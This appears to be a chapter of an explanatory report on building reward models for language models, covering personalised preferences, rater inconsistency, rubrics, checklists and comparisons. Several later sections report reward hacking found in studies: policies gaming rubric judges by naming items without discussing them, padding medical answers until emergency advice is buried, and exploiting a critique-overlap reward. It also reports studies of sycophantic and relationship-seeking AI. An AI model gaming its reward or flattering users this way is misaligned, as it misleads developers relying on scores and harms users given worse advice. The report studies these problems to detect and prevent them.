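- **The rejected answers are worse in general.** Human raters gave them 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the preferred answers. They were also less relevant. A reward model can often pick the right answer by recognising ordinary quality, as in the supervisor example.
- **The two kinds of answer differ slightly in style.** A simple classifier that counted only function words such as "the" and "of" identified the preferred answers 61% to 65% of the time, close to what some reward models scored. But rewriting all the answers changed reward models' accuracy by at most about 2 points, so style probably doesn't explain most of their performance.
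- **The model that wrote the pairs also tops the table.** Gemini 3 Flash may find its own answers easier to judge, and it also set the upper limit of 97.8% to 99.1%.
- **Each user has only one question.** The benchmark can't test whether a reward model learns someone's preferences from one task and applies them to the next.

The users also never chose between the two answers. The benchmark measures whether an answer meets a list of needs, which may differ from whether the person would prefer it.

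Ma and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform when used to choose answers and train policies. They compared six scalar reward models. Their benchmark predicted the results better than two earlier ones, but its rank correlation with them was only 0.26 for choosing the best of 16 answers and 0.37 for PPO. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both tests. A developer should therefore use the benchmark to find weak points, and choose between reward models by testing them on the product's own users.

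### How much individual rankings of models differ

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tested whether the overall ranking of language models on Chatbot Arena matches what individual voters prefer. They ranked 20 models separately for each of the 115 users with at least 25 votes, then measured the correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

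Gârbacea and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 when they calculated the rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, and 0.43 when they used Elo, a rating system from chess. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, and suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences.

But both methods used the same votes, so taste can't explain the difference between 0.04 and 0.43. Small samples are a more likely cause. Users asked 59 different questions on average, so with one vote per question and two models per vote, each of the 20 models would appear about six times for a typical user.

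A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose all 115 users have exactly the same taste, and the models' true win rates typically vary by 15 percentage points around the average. With six votes per model, chance alone shifts each win rate by about 20 points. The expected correlation between one user's ranking and the true one is then about

15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6.

For a user with only 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.43, even though nobody disagrees. The 15-point figure is invented, so this doesn't show that the users agreed, only that a correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence of different tastes.

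With so few votes, a model may also win every comparison for one user. Bradley–Terry then has no best finite score for it, because raising the score always improves the fit. If several models do this, their order can depend on software details. Elo starts every model at the same rating and moves it by at most 32 points per vote, so a few lucky wins have less effect.

The confidence intervals show that the average correlation is reliably low across users, but it would also be low if every user's ranking were mostly noise. A better test is to split each person's votes in half at random and rank the models separately in each half. If the two rankings agree no better with each other than with the overall ranking, the votes can't show a personal preference. Users also have to be compared on similar topics, because someone who asks about code and someone who asks for poems may prefer different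 models without having different tastes.

### What should stay the same for everyone

Personalisation can vary the weight of any criterion between users, including criteria whose weight shouldn't vary. Suppose a reward model has two components, truthfulness and warmth, and a user's choices suggest weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The user asks about a changing mole. One response falsely says there is nothing to worry about, and scores 0 for truthfulness and 3 for warmth. Another accurately recommends seeing a doctor, and scores 4 for truthfulness and 1 for warmth. The false response gets the higher weighted total, 2.7 compared with 1.3.

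The user does prefer warmth, but that doesn't make the mole harmless. A developer can avoid this problem by giving truthfulness a fixed weight of 1 for everyone instead of a personal weight. The accurate response then wins by 4.9 to 2.7, and the user's preference can still decide between two accurate responses. A large enough score for warmth can still outweigh truthfulness, so serious errors need a separate check or a limit that personal preferences can't override.

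The same applies to harm, especially to other people. A user who always prefers insulting jokes about their colleagues shouldn't be able to teach the system to write threats. Some users, like the biologists in a controlled research setting mentioned earlier, should get information that others don't, but that permission should depend on a verified role, not on which responses they have liked.

Tone, length, humour and technical level are safer to personalise, although a remembered preference won't suit every request. Flattery is harder to classify because some people want praise. If the developer treats it as a matter of taste, the score will reward flattering those users more, but if the developer sets the same limit for everyone, some users will find the assistant too cold. More data about each user won't settle which choice is right, so the developer has to decide before fitting the weights.

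## Deciding how much context and repetition a judgement needs

Pooled and personalised scores both rely on the assumption that people have settled preferences and that a quick choice between two responses reveals them. Survey and decision researchers have questioned this kind of assumption for decades. If it is wrong, a developer may be fitting a user's weights to choices that the same user wouldn't repeat next week.

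### Choices without a settled preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to RLHF and describes three other things a rating can reflect.

A rater may have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions months earlier. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results.

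A rater may also form an opinion only when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind. In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described this as the construction of preference. For example, people choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when they read the equivalent 10% mortality rate. People also sometimes choose A over B when asked to pick one, but give B the higher score when asked to score both. A constructed preference partly reflects what the rater cares about, but it may change with the wording or setting.

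Finally, a rater may have misunderstood the task or not read the response properly.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with judgements about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

Random answers do limited damage. Suppose raters with a real opinion prefer A 90% of the time, but 30% of all choices are coin tosses. A then wins

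0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from about 2.2 to about 1.3. The reward model still ranks A first. The damage is greater when raters' answers depend on something the reward model can detect, such as a particular phrase, because the model can then learn to reward the phrase.

### Scoring the same response more than once

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, whose participants scored responses on a 100-point scale. They used a language model to find near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. Of the 683 pairs, 136 (about 20%) were inconsistent.

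That percentage is uncertain because it doesn't fit well with another published figure, an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 pairs. The 547 consistent pairs each differ by less than 15 points, so the other 136 would have to differ by more than 58 points on average. But the inconsistent cases that the researchers examined closely differed by only 35 points on average.

There were 44 of these cases, in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The researchers classified them by reading them:

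| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Misunderstood task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 (2%) | Agreement that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

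Some people who gave the same response different scores may have had an opinion that depended on context missing from the analysis. The researchers reasoned that no opinion of a greeting could place it at both ends of the scale, but PRISM's participants scored the opening responses of up to four models together, so a greeting might score 100 beside three poor responses and 50 beside a warmer one. The researchers also didn't require the earlier turns of the conversation to match. One participant thanked a model for its advice and scored the same "You're welcome" reply 100 once and 50 another time, perhaps because the advice was better the first time.

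The percentages also describe only the 44 inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Eighteen of those cases were greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, which a developer can leave out of a preference dataset.

The team found similar inconsistencies in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful different prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Across pairs of equivalent prompts, 71% of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

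When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of raters also scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm. However, a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so this filter may select strict raters instead of careful ones. The researchers say it is still unclear whether filtering improves a reward model.

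### Choices that change over days

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) deliberately repeated questions about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The team changed the order of the features and the position of the patients each time to make the repeats harder to recognise.

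On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give the same answer on two occasions only

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the time. Some of the disagreement among InstructGPT's raters may likewise have come from individuals who would have answered differently on another day.

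The kidney choices were unfamiliar and morally difficult, and they didn't involve AI responses, so the percentages don't measure how often people change their minds about two drafts of an email. A developer can use the same study design to measure that.

Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. When the team trained a separate model for each participant, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also increased as participants made more choices after training.

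A developer might respond by giving more weight to recent choices. This makes sense if people have changed their minds after reflection, but not if they have become tired. Some participants based their later choices on fewer features, which could mean either that they had worked out what mattered to them or had stopped reading carefully. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone, so they also need to ask people for their reasons.

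### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Developers could also ask people directly what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested how well this works by comparing the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their scores for 29,347 responses.

Whether people's stated priorities matched their preferences depended on how the researchers measured each quality. People who prioritised a quality such as creativity tended to prefer responses from models that other participants considered strong on it. But they didn't prefer responses that scored higher on a text measure designed to match that quality. Features that the survey hadn't mentioned, including length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to the scores.

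People may know which qualities they like without knowing which features of a text make it seem to have them. The text measures may also have captured those qualities poorly. In either case, a developer can't safely turn "I value creativity" into a reward for unusual words.

Specific requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. A settings page should therefore ask whether users want shorter or longer answers. Asking how important helpfulness is would reveal less, since PRISM's participants rated its importance at 89.6 out of 100 on average.

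Participants differed consistently in how much they favoured longer responses, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate each person's preference well. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved them by 1.11 points.

### What a rater cannot see yet

A consistent rater can still be wrong about how well a response will work for the user. Suppose a user asks how to stop a tap dripping. One response confidently explains how to replace the washer, and the other asks what kind of tap it is. A rater prefers the first. The user then takes the tap apart and finds a ceramic cartridge with no washer to replace, but the dataset still records the first response as the better one.

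*RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback with hindsight. A real or simulated user acts on an assistant's advice, for example by buying a product, and a language model simulates the outcome. The evaluator sees whether the product met the user's needs before judging the advice, because feedback based on immediate satisfaction can reward a chatbot for making users expect a good outcome, whether or not they get one.

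Hindsight feedback is only as accurate as the simulation. If the simulation is also based on a tap with a washer, the evaluator will approve the bad advice with more confidence than before. Asking real users a week later avoids this problem, but the developer has to wait, and users who reply may differ from those who don't.

A single comparison also can't show whether people will tire of a style. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares AI that behaves as if it wants a relationship with the user with AI that avoids this. The relationship-seeking version improved people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more, but this effect weakened by 0.12 points per session, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.04 for the other version. The gap therefore narrowed by less than a point over ten sessions, and a rater who sees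 each style once couldn't detect that narrowing. The relationship-seeking version also brought no lasting improvement in wellbeing.

Longer studies can also measure other effects. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 US adults to sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Participants in the AI groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers asked every week whether participants preferred AI to people for personal advice. They also recorded time spent with others and actions taken on the advice. OpenAI ran a user trial before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but the trial didn't directly measure effects like these.

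A stateless comparison also cannot show whether a reply suits the moment. Someone who usually enjoys jokes about their cooking may not want one an hour after ruining a dinner for their in-laws. If they ask only how to remove burnt sauce from a pan, the rater cannot know about the dinner.

### Comparing websites after trying them

People can try out a website in a few minutes, so it is practical to collect judgements after use. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) collected such judgements for 6,858 pairs of websites, including games, shop fronts and data tools. Users of Arena, the platform behind LMArena, asked two unnamed models to build a site and voted for the result they preferred. The researchers kept votes only from people who had spent between one and ten minutes on the sites. Users judged the results of their own requests, so nobody had to guess what the user wanted.

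The researchers then tested whether automatic judges could predict these votes better if they also had evidence of how the sites worked. A computer-use agent, which is an AI system that controls a mouse and keyboard, performed 30 actions on each site and recorded what happened. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash as the judge:

| Evidence given to the judge | Agreement with users' votes |
|---|---|
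| Code | 65.6% |
| Code and a screenshot | 67.6% |
| Code, a screenshot and the recording | 69.1% |

A reward model trained on earlier votes improved from 68.2% to 70.2% with recordings, but another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, didn't improve. These modest gains show that using a site can reveal information that code and pictures don't. It's unclear whether using the sites changed people's minds, because they didn't vote before trying them. In ten minutes, users can also find a broken button but can't learn whether a budgeting tool is still convenient after a month.

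### When to set aside a known preference

An assistant that remembers its users has more context but can misuse it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether assistants set aside a valid preference when it shouldn't guide the answer. The benchmark has 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same user preference and request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one.

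For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. In one situation they can afford a hand-poured cup, and in the other their prepaid wristband has only enough credit for coffee from a self-service urn.

The team ran two tests on eight models. In the first, the models chose from four prepared replies, and the best model chose suitable replies for both situations in 66.4% of pairs. In the second, the models wrote their own answers, and another language model judged whether each answer used the preference and suited the situation. The models succeeded in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs. In 71% to 92% of the scored pairs, they used the preference in both situations.

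In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 picked the cheap coffee from the prepared replies when credit was short, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Some coffee lovers would agree, so it's debatable whether this answer is wrong. The situations are also synthetic, and the researchers excluded answers that offered one option with the preference and one without. But the models used the preference in both situations so often that a few debatable cases can't explain the whole result.

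A prompt explaining that a preference can be true without applying to the situation helped somewhat, raising GPT-6 Astra's success rate for written answers from 17.9% to 26.8%. Filtering memories by topic is unlikely to help, because a preference can match the topic of a request without applying to it, as a preference for hand-poured coffee can with a question about coffee. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs.

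Lu and colleagues tested assistants, not reward models, but a personalised reward model that scores responses higher whenever they match the user profile would encourage the same mistake. Training data for personalised reward models should include pairs in which the better response does not follow a known preference.

### Judging with the relevant history

*PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge if a response uses a user's history correctly. Each of its 403 synthetic scenarios has a long conversation, a new request and two responses, one of which uses the history correctly. In one scenario, a mother repeatedly mentions her daughter's severe peanut allergy while choosing a gym, then asks whether her daughter could use the gym's nutrition station. The bad response is friendly and fluent, but it recommends the station without mentioning nuts.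 A rater who hasn't seen the history could easily prefer it.

With the full history, five judges picked the better response in 89.0% of pairs when they compared the two directly. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one received the higher score in only 63.0% of pairs.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because the separate scores tied in 35.9% of pairs and ranked the worse response first in only about 1%. If a tie counts as half a success, as in the earlier definition of preference accuracy, separate scoring reaches about 81%. A scale with more than five points might break some of these ties.

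Removing relevant history had a larger effect. In a further test on 50 scenarios, the judges decided separately whether each response used the history correctly. They succeeded on a pair only if they accepted the good response and recognised the error in the bad one:

| History shown | Pairs judged correctly | Good responses wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 64.0% | 12.4% |
| Full, without some unrelated turns | 60.8% | 14.4% |
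| Full, without the relevant turns | 19.6% | 67.6% |
| None, only the new request | 38.8% | 20.8% |

The judges did worse when they saw a history with the relevant turns missing than when they saw no history. They rejected many good responses because they had enough history to expect an explanation for a personal detail, but couldn't see the turn that explained it. A memory system that retrieves the wrong entries could mislead a reward model in the same way.

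These results suggest that stateless comparisons may fail on personal questions more because context is missing than because the responses are judged in pairs. Judges compared pairs well when they had the history, but did much worse at judging responses separately when the relevant part of it was missing. However, the researchers didn't run pairwise comparisons without the history, which would test this explanation properly. They also caution that seeing two responses together makes the error easier to notice. In use, an assistant's answer usually appears alone, and the two responses here were deliberately alike except in how they used the history.

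In a sample of 100 scenarios, two graduate students each recognised 94.4% of the errors where a response ignored something important, compared with 63.9% for the best model in the published results. The students recognised only 56.3%, on average, of the errors where a response used information that didn't apply. Developers who give raters a user's history should therefore also tell them to look for details that don't belong in the answer.

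### A repeat-rating test

A dataset builder can measure how much repetition and context a judgement needs before paying for the full dataset. The following test is a simplified version of the designs above:

1. Choose 20 pairs of responses for each kind of task in the dataset.
2. Have 60 raters judge every pair. After each choice, ask whether they had a real preference or were guessing.
3. Two weeks later, mix the same pairs with new ones. Give 30 randomly chosen raters the same task again, and show the other 30 the user's relevant history as well.
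4. Swap the positions of the two responses in half of the repeated pairs.
5. For each kind of task, calculate how often raters repeated their own choice and how often two different raters agreed in the first session.

Each group of 30 raters provides 600 repeated choices per kind of task. The margin of error is then about 4 points either way, or somewhat more because the same people and pairs recur. Suppose these are the results:

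| Kind of pair | Two different raters agree | Same rater repeats the choice | Same rater repeats the choice after seeing the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, one with an obvious error | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Blunt or gentle feedback on a story | 51% | 82% | 55% |
| Two versions of a greeting | 51% | 52% | 51% |

When raters compare the explanations, they agree with one another about as often as they agree with their own earlier judgements. They share a stable preference that the history hardly affects, so one comparison from each of a few raters, made without the history, is enough.

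When raters compare the same two greetings again, they repeat their original choice about half the time, as expected by chance. More raters or longer profiles won't reveal a preference, so the developer should drop these pairs or ask a better question.

For the story feedback, different raters agree only 51% of the time, but each rater usually repeats their own choice. Two groups with opposite tastes, as in the earlier example, would produce this pattern. If all users shared the same mild preference instead, raters would repeat their own choices only 51% of the time. The developer should therefore record who made each choice.

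Like agreement between raters, the repeat rate limits how well any model can predict these choices. If a rater's two answers are independent, the highest possible accuracy lies between

82% and (1 + √(2 × 0.82 − 1)) / 2 = 90%.

As before, the exact limit depends on how evenly the inconsistency is spread over the pairs. If raters remember their first answers, both figures will be too high.

The developer should also compare the repeats with and without swapped positions. If raters repeat 92% of their choices when the order stays the same but only 72% when it changes, they are partly choosing by position. The test can't detect a misunderstanding that a rater applies consistently. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative and someone who takes it to mean comforting can both give consistent answers, so the developer should ask a few raters to explain the criterion in their own words.

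The last column shows whether raters need the history. Between sessions, 18% of the feedback choices changed without the history and 45% changed with it, so the history accounts for about 27 percentage points of the change. The developer should show raters the history for this kind of task, and check on a small sample that it brings their choices closer to those of the users who made the requests.

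## Choosing between comparisons, written criteria and direct checks

If a repeat-rating test shows that raters have a stable preference, a developer can turn that preference into a reward by comparing responses, scoring them against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or checking them with a program or a known answer. A developer who uses comparisons can also have a model reason in writing before it judges, or ask raters to explain their choices.

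### Rubrics scored item by item

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and science prompts, mostly guided by a reference answer. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The essential items are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. An optional item is explaining one of the test results.

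Another language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each item. The reward is

(total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items),

where an essential item weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version worked better overall.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians:

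| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for most of the improvement, and turning that answer into a rubric added about 4 points. HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, which may favour a model trained on them. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on comparisons, so the experiment can't show whether rubrics work better than that kind of reward model.

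*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists with reward models as ways to choose between responses for training. The researchers generated several responses to each instruction, some of them poor, and had a language model list the ways a response could fail. The list became a weighted checklist of yes-or-no questions. They scored pairs of responses against it and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-scoring one. For the baselines, existing reward models chose the better response instead.

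| Who chose the better response | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | **55.1** | **44.8** |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.4 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Checklists | **75.3** | **84.1** | 54.6 | 36.2 |

FollowBench and InFoBench measure whether a response meets the stated requirements. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between whole answers from the model being tested and another model. Checklists did best on the first two benchmarks, and Skywork, a reward model, did best on the others, by more than 8 points on AlpacaEval. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, although checklists were the only signal that improved scores on every benchmark.

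Early in the project, the trained models sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself, so the researchers gave every checklist an item requiring a direct response in a suitable tone. Another drawback is that grading takes a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end GPUs for responses to 130,000 instructions.

### Checks by rule or known answer

A program can count the bullet points when a user asks for exactly three, or compare the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one. These checks involve no raters, so raters' preference for long or confident answers can't affect them.

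Rewarding a model for matching a known answer works well when bad reasoning rarely leads to that answer. Wang and colleagues found in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that language models very rarely reached the right answer to a maths problem through invalid reasoning. Multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, so developers often remove them from maths training data or rewrite them to require a written answer.

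Programs can also check some items on a checklist. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* tested this by training one model on program checks alone, one on a language model's judgements alone, and one on both. The model trained on both scored highest on FollowBench, with 75.3, compared with 73.6 for program checks alone and 73.8 for judgements alone. But on format constraints, which seem the most natural job for a program, adding program checks lowered the score from 68.7 to 64.0. For a starting model with no earlier instruction training, leaving out program checks gave better results on most measures.

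Such a check can fail. In one example, the user wanted a sentence translated into Spanish, and one response was a jumble of Spanish, Chinese and stray symbols. The program gave it 100 out of 100, and the language model gave it 0.

Developers can check responses against known answers for some prompts and use rubrics for others. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites an experiment in which combining the two worked better than using either alone.

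### Generative reward models

Developers train generative reward models, such as RM-R1, as follows:

1. The model reads a prompt and two responses and writes several judgements, each ending in a choice.
2. A judgement earns 1 if its choice matches the one people made, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Training makes the judgements that scored above the group's average more likely.

If six of eight judgements are right, the average score is 0.75. Each right judgement is 0.25 above the average and each wrong one is 0.75 below, so each wrong one receives a stronger correction.

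Training the policy still requires a score for each response, which a model that only chooses between two responses doesn't provide. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a double-elimination tournament among the policy's responses and converted the results into scores.

They also compared scalar and generative reward models on seven benchmarks:

| Reward model | Type | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
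| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | Scalar | 8 billion | 68.7% |
| INF-ORM | Scalar | 70 billion | 71.8% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 7 billion | 57.6% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 32 billion | 70.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that generative models benefit more from size than scalar ones. The figures are consistent with that, but the models also differ in their training data and starting models. The small scalar model scored 11 points higher than the small generative one and doesn't generate text before scoring, so it may suit a developer who can run only a small reward model. A generative model gives written reasons that the developer can read, but those reasons can be flawed even when its choice is right.

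### Written critiques from raters

To reward reasons as well as choices, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a dataset whose raters explained their choices. A second language model extracted the main points from the rater's critique and from the reward model's, and measured how far they overlapped. The reward was

- 0 for a wrong choice
- 1 for a right choice with different reasons
- 1 + λ for a right choice with similar reasons,

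where λ is a number up to 1 that the developer chooses.

The measure of overlap has to penalise irrelevant points as well as missing ones. When the team counted only how many of the rater's points appeared, the reward model exploited the measure, probably because a long list of criticisms usually includes the right one.

Most preference datasets have no critiques, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for pairs without them, and kept updating it as the reward model changed. A simpler approach, which gave the bonus only to pairs that came with critiques, did worse than using no critiques.

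Critiques improved accuracy modestly, by about 2 points. The 7-billion-parameter version's seven scores in the published table average 63.4%, although the table lists their average as 64.8%. Without the reward for reasons, it averaged 61.6%. The effect on a policy was larger. Language models judging the responses preferred the policy trained with critiques 52.3% of the time and the one trained without them 39.4% of the time. The policy trained with critiques also wrote shorter responses.

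A cheaper method is to guess raters' reasons afterwards. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o infer which qualities of style, tone or content had decided each existing choice. They used these guesses to stop repeated rounds of training from drifting towards the most common preferences. The guesses can be wrong, and the only way to check them is to ask the raters.

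### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

A policy can exploit a rubric in two ways. The judge may credit items the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every item and still be poor. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

For the first, they had three leading language models check items that the policy had just started to get credit for. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits in medicine that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. A typical mistake by this judge was to accept a response that met only half of a two-part item. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The result also weakens the main findings of *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the finished models.

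A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. After training on medical prompts with that judge, the three leading models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's response on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by about 1 point, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

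A likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and less than 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content, so the policy learned to include more. All the judges were language models and the team trained each version only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, a similar decline appeared in all four main experiments.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for individual items. A reminder to drink water can then offset a failure to send someone to hospital. The researchers trained models on identical medical criteria and changed only how they combined the criteria. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria from physicians, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear or buried in other advice.

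| How the items were combined | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Added up one by one | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| In groups that count only if every item is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Adding up the items cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the resulting model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. A version with responses 42% shorter was hardly more appropriate, so length wasn't the main cause. Grouping the items or scoring the list as a whole recovered at least a third of the loss, but not all of it.

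For writing tasks, training on summed rubrics raised appropriateness by 16 points, and two judges working without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. The researchers don't know why these results differed from the medical ones. The medical results are therefore a reason to test for this problem in other tasks, but they don't prove that it will occur there.

A developer can run part of that test before training. The researchers edited existing medical answers and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A policy trained on that reward can therefore gain more by mentioning relevant items without discussing them than by giving the main advice.

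### The case for comparisons

People can often tell which of two texts is better without being able to say why. A daughter may reject a line in a eulogy for her father because it doesn't sound like him, even though she has no rule that would have excluded it. A comparison records her judgement anyway, whereas a rubric requires someone to put the reason into words before seeing the response.

A rubric also leaves out whatever its author didn't think of. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that it is easier to list what a response should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. Few people would think to write "does not read like a job reference" on a rubric for eulogies, but a reader comparing such a eulogy with a warmer one will choose the warmer one. In their experiment, judges without the rubric noticed a decline that the rubric didn't capture.

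Wei and colleagues argue that a choice between two poems has a fixed meaning, unlike a score such as 8 out of 10 for one poem. Stated criteria may add little to such choices, just as the survey answers added little in the earlier study of 60 readers.

The case for comparisons is strongest when the person comparing knows the subject and has time to read both texts. Otherwise, an unexplained choice may reflect only a preference for the longer text.

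Comparisons can also help complete a rubric. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities declined as the total rubric score rose. They used an overall preference signal to identify qualities the rubric had left out and added them to the reward. They report that this generally produced better responses than either a single reward or a simple combination of rewards.

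### The case for written criteria

People can inspect, dispute and change a rubric. A doctor who thinks 150 milliequivalents is the wrong dose can point to that item and propose another figure. If a reward model has learned the same mistake from 100,000 comparisons, there is no single line to change, and correcting the mistake means finding or collecting the right comparisons.

Reading written criteria can reveal errors in them, as the sample rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* show. The pitfall item in the bicarbonate rubric describes a bad response, one that fails to mention the risks of overcorrection, while the pitfall item in a chemistry rubric describes a good response, one that avoids a false assumption about solubility. A judge that reads both items literally and gives them the same sign will score one of them backwards. The team found that removing pitfall items made no difference to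 the results, and suggested that this was because models are bad at anticipating errors. Inconsistent wording may be another reason.

Once someone finds a fault in written criteria, they can correct it before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates such repairs. In the medical experiment on combining items, the researchers could likewise regroup the criteria without collecting new judgements. Gunjal and colleagues found that written criteria also made judges of every size better at recognising the preferred medical answer, and helped the smallest ones most.

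These advantages depend on someone reading the criteria. The medical half of *Rubrics as Rewards* contains about 150,000 criteria. A model wrote nearly all of them, and probably nobody checked those. A developer with that many should at least read the criteria that carry the most weight and a random sample of the rest.

### One request: a 200-word eulogy

Suppose a user asks for a 200-word eulogy for her father. She writes that he drove a bus for 31 years, grew tomatoes on his balcony and taught her to swim. She adds that he stopped drinking in 2009, and asks the assistant to leave that out.

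A program can check a text's length by counting the words and accepting, for example, anything from 180 to 220. During training, a penalty that grows with the excess is more useful than a pass or fail, because the policy's reward improves as its texts get closer to the limit, even if they are still too long. Wei and colleagues used such a penalty for short creative texts. A text gained 2 points for winning a comparison, lost 2 for losing one, and lost up to 5 for excess length. A winning text that was far too long therefore scored −3, lower than the −2 for a losing text of the right length.

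A language model can check each factual claim in a draft against the prompt. The draft should fail if it says he drove a train or gives him a brother the user never mentioned. The developer has to define "claim" so that it includes "he never missed a shift" but not "we will miss him". The check should also count how many of the supplied facts the draft uses, because otherwise the safest way to pass is to say nothing about him.

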